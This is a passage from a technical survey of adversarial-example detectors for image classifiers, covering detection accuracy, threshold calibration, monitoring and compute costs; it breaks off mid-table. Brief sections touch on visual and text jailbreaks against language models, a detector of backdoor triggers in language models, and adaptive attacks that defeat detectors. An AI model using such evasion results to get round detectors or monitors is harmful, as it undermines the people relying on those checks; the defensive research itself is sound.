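The auxiliary model must therefore give a probability for every label the protected classifier can give. An ImageNet model cannot directly check the CIFAR-10 label "bird", for example, because ImageNet divides birds into many separate classes. Han and colleagues mainly used ViT-L/16, a large transformer trained on ImageNet. They used it unchanged to protect an ImageNet classifier, but for CIFAR-10 they first trained it for another 20 rounds on that dataset, which counts as refitting the detector.

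They also tried CLIP, a general image-text model that can classify images from a list of class names without further training. The table gives ROC-AUCs averaged over ten attack settings, for an ordinary protected classifier and for an adversarially trained one. The settings include PGD, C&W, AutoAttack, Square, an attack that uses only the predicted label, and one computed on a different network.

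| Auxiliary model | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.968 |
| CLIP | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.953 | 0.943 |
| Adversarially trained convolutional network | 0.951 | 0.928 | 0.969 | 0.951 |

The CLIP version is close to a dataset-agnostic detector. It used the same trained model for both datasets and changed only the list of class names. A deployed version would also need a new threshold. Han and colleagues think CLIP did worse on ImageNet because it classifies clean images there less accurately. If so, PID with CLIP would probably do badly in a domain whose classes CLIP cannot recognise, such as types of tissue damage in medical scans.

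The auxiliary model also has to make different mistakes from the protected classifier. When Han and colleagues attacked a VGG19 classifier with PGD, an ordinary ResNet-34 gave high confidence to the same wrong labels, because attacks often transfer between convolutional networks. The attacks fooled transformers and adversarially trained networks less easily.

PID's false positive rate is likely to be higher in practice than in these results, because Han and colleagues selected images that the protected classifier got right. PID cannot distinguish an attack from an ordinary mistake by the classifier. Their adversarially trained VGG19 correctly classifies 74.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the ViT 98.4%, so the ViT is right and the classifier wrong on at least 24% of clean images. PID would give many of these a high score. Flagging them may be useful because the classifier's label is wrong,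 but they are still false positives for an adversarial detector. A threshold high enough to pass most of them would also let some attacks through.

Under an adaptive attack that pushed both models towards the same wrong label, PID's ROC-AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.581 on CIFAR-10 and to 0.793 on ImageNet. When the protected classifiers were adversarially trained, it was 0.872 on CIFAR-10 and 0.860 on ImageNet.

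### Comparing images with text prompts

CLIP turns an image and a text into vectors and measures how similar they are by the cosine of the angle between them. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover and colleagues use this to compare an image with ten descriptions of damage, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". Their detector, A4D, never uses the protected classifier. It has four steps:

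1. Measure the similarity of 200 clean images from the new dataset to each of the ten prompts.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation for each prompt, and use them to convert the similarities to a common scale.
3. Find the direction v in which the converted similarities of the clean images vary most. This is their first principal component.
4. For a new image, convert its ten similarities in the same way to get a vector u, and compute the score s = uᵀv.

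With only two prompts, converted similarities of 2 and 1 and a direction of (0.8, 0.6) would give a score of 2.2.

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because v and −v describe the same variation. Reversing the sign would turn a ROC-AUC of 0.95 into 0.05. Anyone reimplementing A4D therefore has to choose it, for instance so that greater similarity to the damage prompts raises the score.

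Moving A4D to another dataset requires refitting only its means, standard deviations and direction, and 200 clean images are enough for this. The paper's main claim, that A4D needs neither adversarial examples nor access to the classifier, is therefore correct for someone who adopts the finished detector.

The design did depend on adversarial examples. Krakover and colleagues chose the prompts by their performance on validation images, and found that a prompt similar to the chosen ones, "A noisy image", hardly separated clean images from attacked ones. They also used adversarial examples to compare the principal component with simpler ways of combining the similarities. The principal component had an average ROC-AUC of 0.925, compared with 0.910 for a method based on the mean, so this choice mattered less than the choice of prompts.

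That comparison used TinyImageNet and the transformer DeiT-Small. All seven ROC-AUCs for the chosen method are identical to the main results for DeiT-Small, so the validation and test images may have been the same. If they were, the main results for that classifier are somewhat optimistic.

The table shows the range of ROC-AUCs over four protected classifiers for A4D and for a simple wavelet-based noise estimate. Wavelets are filters that separate fine detail from coarse structure.

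| Attack | A4D | Wavelet noise estimate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.938–0.996 | 0.941–0.996 |
| PGD | 0.954–0.997 | 0.873–0.974 |
| AutoAttack | 0.968–0.998 | 0.877–0.977 |
| BIM | 0.832–0.994 | 0.699–0.904 |
| Square | 0.936–0.982 | 0.569–0.705 |
| C&W | 0.628–0.863 | 0.504–0.509 |
| DeepFool | 0.635–0.856 | 0.500–0.506 |

The wavelet estimate uses no general model but detects FGSM about as well as A4D does, so much of what A4D detects in FGSM images may be noise. Krakover and colleagues found that the perturbations from C&W and DeepFool follow the image's edges, while those from the other attacks look more like random noise. This explains why both A4D and the wavelet estimate do worse on C&W and DeepFool. It also suggests that A4D could flag grainy but unaltered photographs, as the energy detector of Moitra and colleagues might.

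The experiments also included StreetSurfaceVis, a set of road photographs published after CLIP, to rule out CLIP having seen the test images in training. The main results are not reported separately for the two datasets or labeled with the one they come from, so they do not show whether A4D works equally well on both, or whether the averages and direction from one would work on the other.

A4D uses only descriptions of damage, whereas the detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* uses 70 prompts about ordinary content in seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The classifier it protects is itself a CLIP-style model, which labels an image by comparing it with a description of each class. An attack that changes the label may also change the image's similarity to the 70 prompts.

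The detector summarises these similarities in 43 numbers. Four for each category give its total, average, spread and highest similarity. Most of the rest measure whether related prompts give similar responses, how much the responses change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred, and their Mahalanobis distance from the responses for clean images. A small network then turns the 43 numbers into a score.

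The general model and the prompts stay the same on every dataset, but the clean averages, the covariance matrices and the small network change. The published procedure therefore involves retraining for each new dataset, and training the network also requires adversarial examples.

The table compares the response-profile detector with a much simpler score, the model's confidence in its own label. It gives ROC-AUCs for one of the three CLIP-style models, with a separate detector trained for each attack and dataset.

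| Dataset and attack | Response profile | Confidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.989 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 0.996 | 0.704 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 0.990 | 0.944 |
| STL-10, PGD | 0.980 | 0.674 |
| STL-10, C&W | 0.982 | 0.626 |
| STL-10, AutoAttack | 0.994 | 0.882 |
| TinyImageNet, PGD | 0.982 | 0.994 |
| TinyImageNet, C&W | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| TinyImageNet, AutoAttack | 0.999 | 1.000 |

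Confidence alone was slightly better than the trained detector on TinyImageNet but far worse on STL-10, so a general model does not guarantee that the same simple score works on every dataset. The response profile was more consistent, but only after training on each dataset. When the detector was trained on PGD alone, its ROC-AUC on the other attacks was between 0.901 and 0.998 across all datasets and models.

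Developers could probably simplify the part fitted to clean images by dropping the Mahalanobis distances. On CIFAR-10, a version that omitted these distances and one other feature had a ROC-AUC of 0.986 against PGD, compared with 0.987 for the full detector. Dropping the distances would remove the covariance matrices, but the small network would still need training.

Attacks that took the detector into account lowered its average ROC-AUC to 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10. The best of four distance-based detectors using the same general model averaged 0.693 and 0.752 in that comparison.

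### Computing fixed statistics of the image

*FeatureLens* avoids pretrained networks altogether. The formulas for its 51 features are almost entirely fixed:

- Nine features describe the image's frequencies, including how its energy divides between coarse and fine detail.
- 39 describe gradients, here meaning changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and include a histogram of their directions.
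- Two describe edges and texture.
- One measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images, using a statistical distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

The MMD feature depends directly on the dataset because someone has to choose the reference images. The detector also scales each feature using its mean and standard deviation over a particular collection of images. The small classifier depends on its training images too. The experiments used three kinds of classifier: a support vector machine, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Each attack had 3,000 clean and 3,000 adversarial images, with 60% used for training.

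When training and test attacks matched, accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.9%. Across different attacks, XGBoost averaged 95.2%. In this table, DAmageNet is a ready-made collection of adversarial images based on ImageNet.

| Classifier | Training attack | Test attack | Accuracy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | C&W | PGD | 99.4% | 0.999 |
| XGBoost | PGD | C&W | 91.6% | 0.998 |
| XGBoost | PGD | DAmageNet | 91.9% | 0.997 |
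| XGBoost | C&W | DAmageNet | 89.8% | 0.993 |
| Small neural network | C&W | DAmageNet | 86.2% | 0.992 |

In the last row, the ROC-AUC is nearly perfect, yet the detector misclassifies almost 14% of the images. A new threshold could therefore remove many of the errors without changing the features or the classifier.

FeatureLens's 99.7% accuracy on C&W is surprisingly high for simple image statistics, given that the wavelet estimate in Krakover and colleagues' experiments was no better than chance against that attack. FeatureLens had the advantage of training on C&W examples, and its attack settings may have produced larger perturbations. The clean and adversarial images may also have gone through different resizing or compression, which would also show up in the statistics. To rule this out, developers can pass clean images through every step of the attack procedure except the perturbation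 and check whether the detector flags them.

*FeatureLens* also includes a proof that the features of a clean image and its attacked version are linearly separable. The proof places a boundary halfway between the two, which works for any two distinct points. Each pair of images can have a different boundary, so the proof does not show that one detector can separate all clean images from all attacked ones.

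The detector was less accurate on visual jailbreaks, which are images altered to make a vision-language model answer requests it should refuse. Accuracy was 86.8% when the change to the image was limited to 16/255 and 98.2% when it was unlimited. Like the others, these tests vary the attack rather than the image collection.

### Testing a batch instead of a single input

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) detects whether a batch of inputs as a whole differs from clean data. It does not identify which inputs are adversarial, so its results cannot be compared with the other detectors' detection rates. It could be used to alert the operator to inspect the batch or switch on another defence.

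The method takes features from just before the protected classifier's final decision and compares the batch with a reference set of clean images. It first measures how widely the features are spread:

V = average similarity of an input to itself − average similarity between different inputs.

The similarity measure is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 for very different ones. If pairs of clean images have an average similarity of 0.6, V is 0.4. If pairs in the new batch average 0.3, V is 0.7. The first test statistic is the squared difference between the two V values, which is 0.09 in this example.

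The second statistic measures how stable the features are under small random noise. The method adds noise to each input several times and records how its features vary, individually and together. It then compares these patterns between the clean images and the batch. Adversarial examples often lie near a boundary between classes, so noise may change their features more or in different ways.

USAD combines the two statistics in a vector t:

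T = tᵀ Σ⁻¹ t.

The matrix Σ describes how the statistics vary together when both groups are clean. Zhou and colleagues estimate it by repeatedly drawing two groups from the clean images. Using Σ prevents the method from counting the same evidence twice when the statistics usually rise together.

A permutation test then sets the threshold. It mixes the reference images with the batch, divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates T. After many repetitions, it flags the original batch if its T is higher than about 95% of the shuffled values. If the batch comes from the same distribution as the reference images, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

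The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 batches that the tests flagged when every input was an adversarial example with a budget of 4/255. SAMMD is an earlier batch test that mainly compares feature averages.

| Test and attack | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD, PGD | 29% | 49% | 83% |
| USAD, PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD, adaptive attack | 82% | 99.8% | 100% |

Larger batches give a clearer signal, which helps even against an adaptive attacker, but the signal weakens when most of the batch is clean. In tests with batches of 50, USAD flagged 90% of batches when 40% of the examples were adversarial, but only 35% when 20% were. The spread statistic alone flagged 78% of the batches with 20% adversarial examples, so combining the two statistics made detection worse in this case.

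Rare attacks are therefore hard to catch. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, about 95% of batches of 50 contain no attack, and most of the others contain only one. The false alarm rate also applies to whole batches. With 10,000 clean inputs divided into 200 batches, a 5% rate means about 10 false alarms, so someone would have to inspect or reject 500 inputs.

Moving USAD to a new dataset requires new reference images and a new Σ, but the only network that needs training is the protected classifier. The reference images have to show the right kind of subject under current conditions. Zhou and colleagues note that harmless changes in the data can also trigger the test, so a new camera or different lighting could cause repeated false alarms.

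### What remains dataset-specific

Of the detectors for single inputs, only PID with CLIP was applied to more than one dataset with all its trained parts unchanged. For a new dataset, A4D recomputes only a few averages and a direction. BEYOND needs more training, as does PID with a fine-tuned transformer, but neither needs adversarial examples. The published versions of the response-profile detector and FeatureLens need both clean and adversarial images.

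| Method | General part | Part fitted per dataset | Data needed from a new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEYOND | Comparison with altered copies | Encoder as tested, classification head and thresholds | Clean images, with labels for the head |
| PID with ViT-L/16 | Network pretrained on ImageNet | Fine-tuned network if the classes differ, and threshold | Labelled clean images if the classes differ, otherwise clean images |
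| PID with CLIP | CLIP | List of class names and threshold | Class names and clean images |
| A4D | CLIP and ten prompts | Means, standard deviations, direction and threshold | 200 clean images, plus clean images for the threshold |
| Response profiles | CLIP-style model and 70 prompts | Clean statistics, small network and threshold | Clean images and adversarial examples |
| FeatureLens | Formulas for the 51 features | Reference set, feature scaling, small classifier and threshold | Clean images and adversarial examples |
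| USAD, for batches | Two test statistics and the permutation test | Reference set and Σ, with features from the protected classifier | Clean images |

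## Setting the detection threshold on each dataset

A shift in all of a detector's scores leaves its ROC-AUC unchanged but makes the old threshold wrong. A detector whose network works on a new dataset may therefore still need clean data from that dataset to recalibrate the threshold. Moitra and colleagues, for example, used 200 clean images when they moved their energy detector to each of the CIFAR datasets.

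### When all the scores shift

Suppose that on dataset A, clean and adversarial scores are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 0 and 2 respectively. On dataset B, both means are higher by 1.

| Dataset | Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.645 | 5% | 64% | 0.92 |
| B | 1.645 (old) | 26% | 91% | 0.92 |
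| B | 2.645 (new) | 5% | 64% | 0.92 |

The detector flags five times as many clean inputs on dataset B, so its higher detection rate there does not mean that it works better. If both means had fallen by 1 instead, the old threshold would flag only 0.4% of clean inputs and 26% of adversarial ones.

A new threshold cannot restore lost separation between clean and adversarial scores. If both standard deviations on dataset B were 2, a threshold of 4.29 would bring the false positive rate back to 5%, but the detection rate would be only 26%. The ROC-AUC would fall to 0.76.

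*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects in a detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger activates in a language model. The detector measures how often the model accepts words that a smaller model proposes, and treats a low rate as suspicious. On clean inputs, the average rate was about 0.83 for maths problems and 0.68 for summaries, so the two tasks need different thresholds. The detector also separated triggered inputs from clean ones less well on summaries, with a ROC-AUC of 0.874 compared with 1.000 for maths. Wen and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on representative inputs rather than training a new detector for every dataset.

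### The threshold rule

Yun and colleagues use a general rule to set the threshold for RLT, their detector of inconsistencies between a classifier's layers:

1. Choose the target false positive rate, α.
2. Score n clean inputs that played no part in building the detector.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Flag a new input if its score is higher than this threshold.

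With 200 clean images and a target false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the score at rank 191, counting from the lowest (201 × 0.95 = 190.95, rounded up). Nine of the 200 images score higher.

The rule keeps the average false positive rate at or below α, whatever the shape of the score distribution. This is because a new clean image from the same source as the 200 is equally likely to take any of the 201 ranks. The detector flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, which has probability 10/201, or 4.98%. Tied scores can only lower this probability.

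The extra 1 in the formula matters for small samples. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* describes a threshold at the plain (1 − α) quantile of the clean scores. With 200 clean images and a 5% target, that threshold would usually be the 190th lowest score, which gives an average false positive rate of 11/201, or about 5.5%.

The rule also sets a minimum sample size, because k cannot exceed n. The smallest usable n is 19 for a target of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer images, the rule sets the threshold to infinity and the detector flags nothing. At the minimum, the threshold is the highest clean score, so one unusual image can determine it. The false positive rate then has about a 13% chance of being more than twice the target.

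### How much the rate varies

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples. A developer normally has only one sample, and its threshold may be too high or too low. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the exact distribution of the false positive rate when scores have no ties. For 200 calibration images and a 5% target, the rate follows a Beta(10, 191) distribution, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, and 90% of calibration samples give a rate between roughly 2.7% and 7.7%.

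*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) approximates the variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2). Halving the standard deviation therefore takes about four times as many images.

Yun and colleagues measured this variation for RLT on CIFAR-10. They drew 100 calibration sets of each size and tested every threshold on the same 5,000 held-out clean images. The expected values below come from the Beta distribution.

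| Calibration images | Average FPR | Measured standard deviation | Expected standard deviation | FPR at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 points | 2.15 points | 8.32% |
| 250 | 5.04% | 1.17 points | 1.34 points | 7.04% |
| 500 | 5.50% | 0.89 points | 0.97 points | 7.12% |
| 1,000 | 5.31% | 0.59 points | 0.69 points | 6.20% |
| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 points | 0.44 points | 5.76% |

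The measured variation is smaller than expected, especially for large samples, probably because all the samples came from one pool of 5,000 images and so overlapped. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* suggests about 1,000 calibration inputs for most purposes, but a target of 0.1% needs many more, since 1,000 is barely above the minimum for that target.

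A developer who needs more certainty that the false positive rate will stay within 5% can aim for a lower average rate by setting the threshold at a higher-ranked calibration score. With 200 calibration images, using rank 195 instead of 191 keeps the rate at or below 5% for about 94% of calibration samples. The average rate falls to 3%, and on dataset A this would reduce the detection rate from 64% to about 55%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that keeps the false positive rate within a stated bound at every threshold at once, for a chosen share of calibration samples, such as 90%.

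### What the guarantee assumes

The rule assumes that the calibration scores and future clean scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Random draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. The assumption fails when the calibration images are CIFAR-10 photographs and the new inputs are street numbers, or when someone changes the camera, the image compression or the protected classifier. A new clean image's score is then no longer equally likely to take each rank among the calibration scores.

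Using the same images to train the detector and to set its threshold also breaks the assumption, so Yun and colleagues keep the two sets separate. If developers refit the ranks that RLT uses to combine its two tests, they need another set of clean images to set the threshold.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the overall rate. If 80% of images are taken during the day and 20% at night, a detector could flag 1% of the daytime images and 21% of the night images and still meet its 5% target. Developers can set a separate threshold for each group if they can identify the group when an image arrives. Each group then needs enough calibration images of its own.

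Unnoticed attacks in the calibration data usually raise the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that such contamination often pushes the false positive rate well below its target and reduces detection. If ten of 200 supposedly clean images were adversarial examples with very high scores, they would fill ranks 191 to 200, and the threshold would be the lowest of those ten scores, above every clean score in the sample.

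### RLT on unchanged and shifted images

To test the rule on data that meet its assumption, Yun and colleagues randomly split the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into equal calibration and evaluation sets. With a target of 5%, RLT flagged 279 of the 5,000 evaluation images, or 5.58%. The random choice of both sets gives a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the 0.58-point difference.

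They then altered the clean images in five ways and measured the false positive rate with the old threshold and with a new one. The rest of the detector stayed the same.

| | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR with old threshold | 78.78% | 35.00% | 6.46% | 5.22% | 4.68% |
| FPR after recalibration | 4.88% | 5.22% | 5.04% | 5.36% | 4.50% |

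Recalibration made little difference on the brightness and contrast sets, but without it RLT would have been unusable on pixelated images. All five sets are altered versions of CIFAR-10, so they test changes in image quality rather than in subject or class.

The size of the change matters as well as its type. In a separate test with random noise, RLT with the old threshold had a false positive rate of only 4.46% at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, but 17.51% at 32/255. However, the test included only images whose predicted class stayed the same, which may have excluded some of the images most affected by the noise.

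### Checking detection after recalibration

Restoring the false positive rate does not guarantee that the detector still catches attacks, and Yun and colleagues report no detection rates for the five shifted sets. Pixelation raised the false positive rate from 5% to 78.78%. If the scores were normally distributed with a constant spread, this would correspond to a rise of 2.4 standard deviations in the mean clean score. Using the figures from dataset A, detection after resetting the threshold would remain at 64% if the adversarial scores rose by the same amount, but would fall below 2% if they did not rise.

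Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors of jailbreaks written as text prompts. They set thresholds with 200 prompts from a curated collection, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. On prompts from real users, one detector, MTK, had a false positive rate between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model.

On Llama-2, recalibrating MTK on real prompts reduced its false positive rate from 23.6% to 5.4%. It also reduced the average detection rate across 12 attack families from 96.5% to 57.0%, although the average ROC-AUC was 0.935. Much of the earlier detection rate had depended on a threshold that also flagged many harmless prompts.

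A small change in the threshold can greatly change the detection rate for one kind of attack. Against SAA, which adds a specially chosen ending to a prompt, MTK detected 11.4% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could change the false positive rate by that much. Developers should therefore report detection rates separately for each attack and repeat the test with several calibration samples.

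Zhou and colleagues got a better result with their batch test. At its original threshold, the test was sensitive to small natural differences between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs, so they raised the threshold until the test flagged only 1% of clean CIFAR-10.1 batches. Each of the test's two statistics, used alone, still detected more than 99% of batches of PGD examples. However, the attacked images came from CIFAR-10, so the result does not show how well the test detects attacks on CIFAR-10.1 images.

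### Choosing the target rate

The best target depends on how common attacks are. Yun and colleagues calculate the system's overall accuracy as

A = (1 − p) · C + p · R,

where p is the share of inputs that are adversarial, C is the share of clean inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly, and R is the system robust accuracy. These are RLT's results against FGSM at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

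| Target FPR | C | R | A if 1% are attacks | A if 50% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.77% | 71.43% | 91.57% | 81.60% |
| 5% | 88.53% | 91.54% | 88.56% | 90.04% |
| 10% | 84.60% | 97.26% | 84.73% | 90.93% |

By this measure, the 5% target is better than the 1% target only if attacks make up more than about 14% of inputs. The formula treats refusing a clean image and accepting a misclassified attack as equally harmful. If accepting the attack were ten times as harmful as refusing the clean image, the 5% target would be better once attacks exceeded about 1.6% of inputs.

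### Monitoring the threshold in use

A threshold that is too low soon becomes obvious, because the system refuses ordinary inputs and reviewers see many false alarms. A threshold that is too high is harder to notice because it causes no complaints, and the small number of flagged inputs can look like good performance or an absence of attacks.

The simplest warning sign is a change in the share of inputs flagged. A developer who calibrates the threshold on 200 images and receives 1,000 clean inputs a day would expect about 50 flags a day. Eighty on the first day would be weak evidence of a problem, because the count varies by chance with both the calibration images and that day's inputs. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the beta-binomial distribution that accounts for both.

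Once the threshold is in use, the calibration error stays constant. If the daily flag rate settles at 6%, it varies by chance by only about 0.75 percentage points, so a day at 9% deserves attention. A higher rate may come from attacks or from a harmless change in the inputs, and the median score can help tell them apart. On dataset A, if 2% of inputs became adversarial, the flag rate would rise from 5% to 6.2%, but the median score would rise by only 0.02. A shift of all scores that produced the same flag rate would raise the median by about 0.1.

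Developers should also track:

- flag rates for each camera, source and predicted class, since an increase in one group may disappear in the overall rate
- the scores of a fixed set of clean images after every software update, which can reveal a change in image processing
- the detection rate on adversarial examples made from recent inputs, since clean scores cannot show whether the detector still catches attacks

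When inputs change gradually, developers can recalibrate on a rolling window of recent data or give older scores less weight. One schedule in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* multiplies a score's weight by 0.99 for every newer score. The threshold then varies about as much as one computed from 200 equally weighted inputs, which is too few for a target of 0.1%. Someone also has to check recent inputs for attacks before using them. Removing every input the detector flagged would also remove the highest clean scores and make the new threshold too low.

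## Estimating design-time and runtime costs

Recalibration and several other jobs recur for as long as a detector is in use. Design-time cost grows with the number of datasets and refits, while runtime cost grows with the number of inputs. Sharing a detector across datasets may therefore save money for a service with little traffic but waste it for a busy one if the shared detector costs more to run per input. Researchers often publish counts of operations and parameters, but labour and prices differ between organisations, so a full estimate needs some assumed figures as well as measured ones.

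### The work before a detector goes into use

The design-time cost of one detector is roughly

data + attacks + (number of trials × training) + validation.

The first term covers collecting and checking clean images and, for some detectors, labelling them. The second applies to supervised detectors. Each trial is one candidate design that the developer trains during tuning. Validation includes the cost of the test attacks.

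Changing the classifier or the data can mean repeating much of this work. RLT, the detector by Yun and colleagues that checks a classifier's layers for inconsistencies, needs refitting for each new classifier. The energy detector by Moitra and colleagues does not use the classifier, so it does not need refitting when the classifier changes. If the images change, both detectors need new validation and probably a new threshold.

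### Counting the passes in an attack

Each step of PGD takes one forward pass through the classifier, to compute its error, and one backward pass, to compute how each colour value affects that error. Ten-step PGD on 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR training sets, takes 500,000 pairs of passes. Training a classifier on the same images for 200 rounds takes 10 million pairs, so the attack uses 5% as much computation. Assuming a GPU completes 2,000 pairs a second, the attack takes just over four minutes and the training takes 83 minutes.

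Other attacks cost more. The table applies attack settings from three papers to the full CIFAR-10 training or test set:

| Attack | Source of the settings | Images | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | Moitra and colleagues | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| PGD, 50 steps | Yun and colleagues | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| C&W, 200 steps | *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* | 50,000 | 10 million |
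| Square, up to 5,000 queries | Yun and colleagues | 10,000 | Up to 50 million, forward only |

Validation can need more computation than generating the training attacks. It also has to include adaptive attacks, which run through both the detector and the classifier. Yun and colleagues ran a 50-step adaptive attack five times at each of three settings. Running these attacks on all 10,000 test images would take 7.5 million passes.

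Training on clean data alone mainly saves labour, not necessarily computation. Yun and colleagues fit RLT's networks and image transformations for 50 rounds. With 40,000 images, each transformation needs 2 million forward and backward passes through the classifier, four times as many as the ten-step attack on 50,000 images.

Training against adaptive attacks takes even more compute because it reruns the attacks every round. Twenty rounds of ten-step attacks on 50,000 images take 10 million passes, compared with 500,000 for a single round, and each pass also runs the detector.

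### Measured training times

Moitra and colleagues report that training their detector takes 1–2 GPU hours on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. The detector has 5,900 parameters, and each of its three layers trains for 500 passes over the data. With 50,000 clean and 50,000 attacked images, training processes 150 million images in total, or between 21,000 and 42,000 a second.

The attacks must have been generated beforehand, because generating new ones in every round would have added 750 million passes through a much larger network. It is unclear whether the 1–2 hours include generating them once, but that takes only about four minutes at the assumed speed. Training the stand-in classifier that the attacks target takes 83 minutes, which could roughly double the total. A developer who already has a suitable classifier with a different design from the protected one can skip this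 training.

Tuning multiplies the GPU time again. Moitra and colleagues trained seven detectors with different target energies, which would take 7–14 GPU hours at the reported speed. Their accuracy differed only marginally, so anyone adopting the method could probably skip this comparison. They might still have to tune the learning rates, which differed between TinyImageNet and the CIFAR datasets. They could also save computation by training on less data, since 40% of CIFAR-100 gave scores close to those from the full dataset.

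The main experiments in the more recent *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* took about 70 hours on Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs. The standard evaluation alone covered 45 combinations of dataset, model and attack, each with its own detector. Dividing 70 by 45 gives about 1.6 hours per combination, including the attacks. This estimate is rough because the 70 hours may cover other experiments and may or may not count each GPU's hours separately.

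The detector's small network has about 52,000 parameters and takes little of that time. Most of the computation goes into running the general model on each image and on three slightly altered copies, so computing features for 50,000 clean and 50,000 attacked images would require 400,000 forward passes. If the developer stores the features, later trials of the small network require almost no extra computation.

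### Computation or labour?

If a GPU hour costs $2 and an hour of labour costs $75, computation is a minor expense for small images. Training the energy detector would cost $2–4, about as much as two or three minutes of labour. Even if two GPUs ran for all 70 hours of the response-profile experiments, the bill would be $280, less than the cost of four hours of labour.

Data can cost far more. RLT used 45,000 clean images before its threshold was set, while moving the energy detector to a new dataset takes 200. If a person spends ten seconds checking each image, 45,000 images take 125 hours and would cost over $9,000, while 200 take 33 minutes. A developer who already trusts the classifier's training images avoids most of this cost, so the amount depends on what data the organisation holds.

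Tuning and validation also require a person to choose the attacks, check that they fool the classifier, investigate failures and decide whether the false positive rate is acceptable. Two working days of this cost $1,200, the same as 600 GPU hours.

Large images need more computation per pass than 32×32 images. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so running ten-step PGD on all of them takes 12.8 million passes, or nearly nine hours at an assumed 400 passes a second. C&W with 200 steps would take 178 hours, or $356 at the same price. Yun and colleagues did not run earlier detectors against AutoAttack on ImageNet because they lacked the memory and computing resources.

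### Operations and parameters at runtime

Two common measures of runtime cost are the number of parameters a detector adds, which determines how much memory it needs, and the number of floating-point operations per input. A GFLOP is a billion such operations. Yun and colleagues compared four methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110, a classifier with 1.73 million parameters:

| Method | GFLOPs | Parameters | Parameters relative to the classifier |
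|---|---|---|---|
| RLT | 0.491 | 2.59 million | 1.49 times |
| LNG | 0.286 | 8.33 million | 4.81 times |
| BEYOND | 0.715 | 20.62 million | 11.91 times |
| Mao et al. | 5.25 | 38.12 million | 22.02 times |

LNG detects adversarial examples using a graph of neighbours, and Mao and colleagues' method uses a self-supervised model to undo perturbations. RLT needs the least memory, but LNG takes about 40% fewer operations. On resource use alone, the choice between RLT and LNG depends on whether memory or computation is scarce.

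The 0.715 GFLOPs reported for BEYOND is probably too low for the detector as He and colleagues designed it. Its encoder processes each image and 50 altered copies, and each of these 51 passes uses nearly all of its 20.62 million parameters at least once. That takes at least 1.05 billion multiplications, more than the 0.715 billion operations reported. If the reported figure is for a single pass, the full detector takes about 36 GFLOPs, or 74 times as many as RLT. A developer could use fewer copies, but He and colleagues chose 50 because fewer could make the comparison less stable and more no longer improved detection much.

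RLT's parameter count can also be a misleading measure of its computation. Its recovery networks have 2.59 million parameters but use each one about once, so they account for only about 1% of the 0.491 GFLOPs. Most of the rest must come from running the classifier, including on transformed images. Shrinking the recovery networks therefore saves memory but hardly any computation. Using one transformation instead of four removes three classifier passes per input.

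Operation counts from different papers are also hard to compare. Moitra and colleagues claim that their detector needs 10 to 100 times fewer parameters and operations than all earlier ones. Their figures support this for parameters, since they list 64,000 to 525,000 for other detectors, apart from feature squeezing at 10 billion. The figures don't support it for operations, since Gong and colleagues' detector takes 477,000 and Moitra and colleagues' takes 500,000 on CIFAR-10. Moitra and colleagues also list only 147,000 operations for TinyImageNet, although its images have four times as many pixels, so the counts may be based on different designs or contain an error.

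Large self-supervised encoders can be much bigger than the classifiers they protect. Yun and colleagues calculated the ratio for three encoders and four classifiers:

| Encoder | Parameters | MobileNet (0.82 million) | ResNet-110 (1.73 million) | RepVGG (7.96 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
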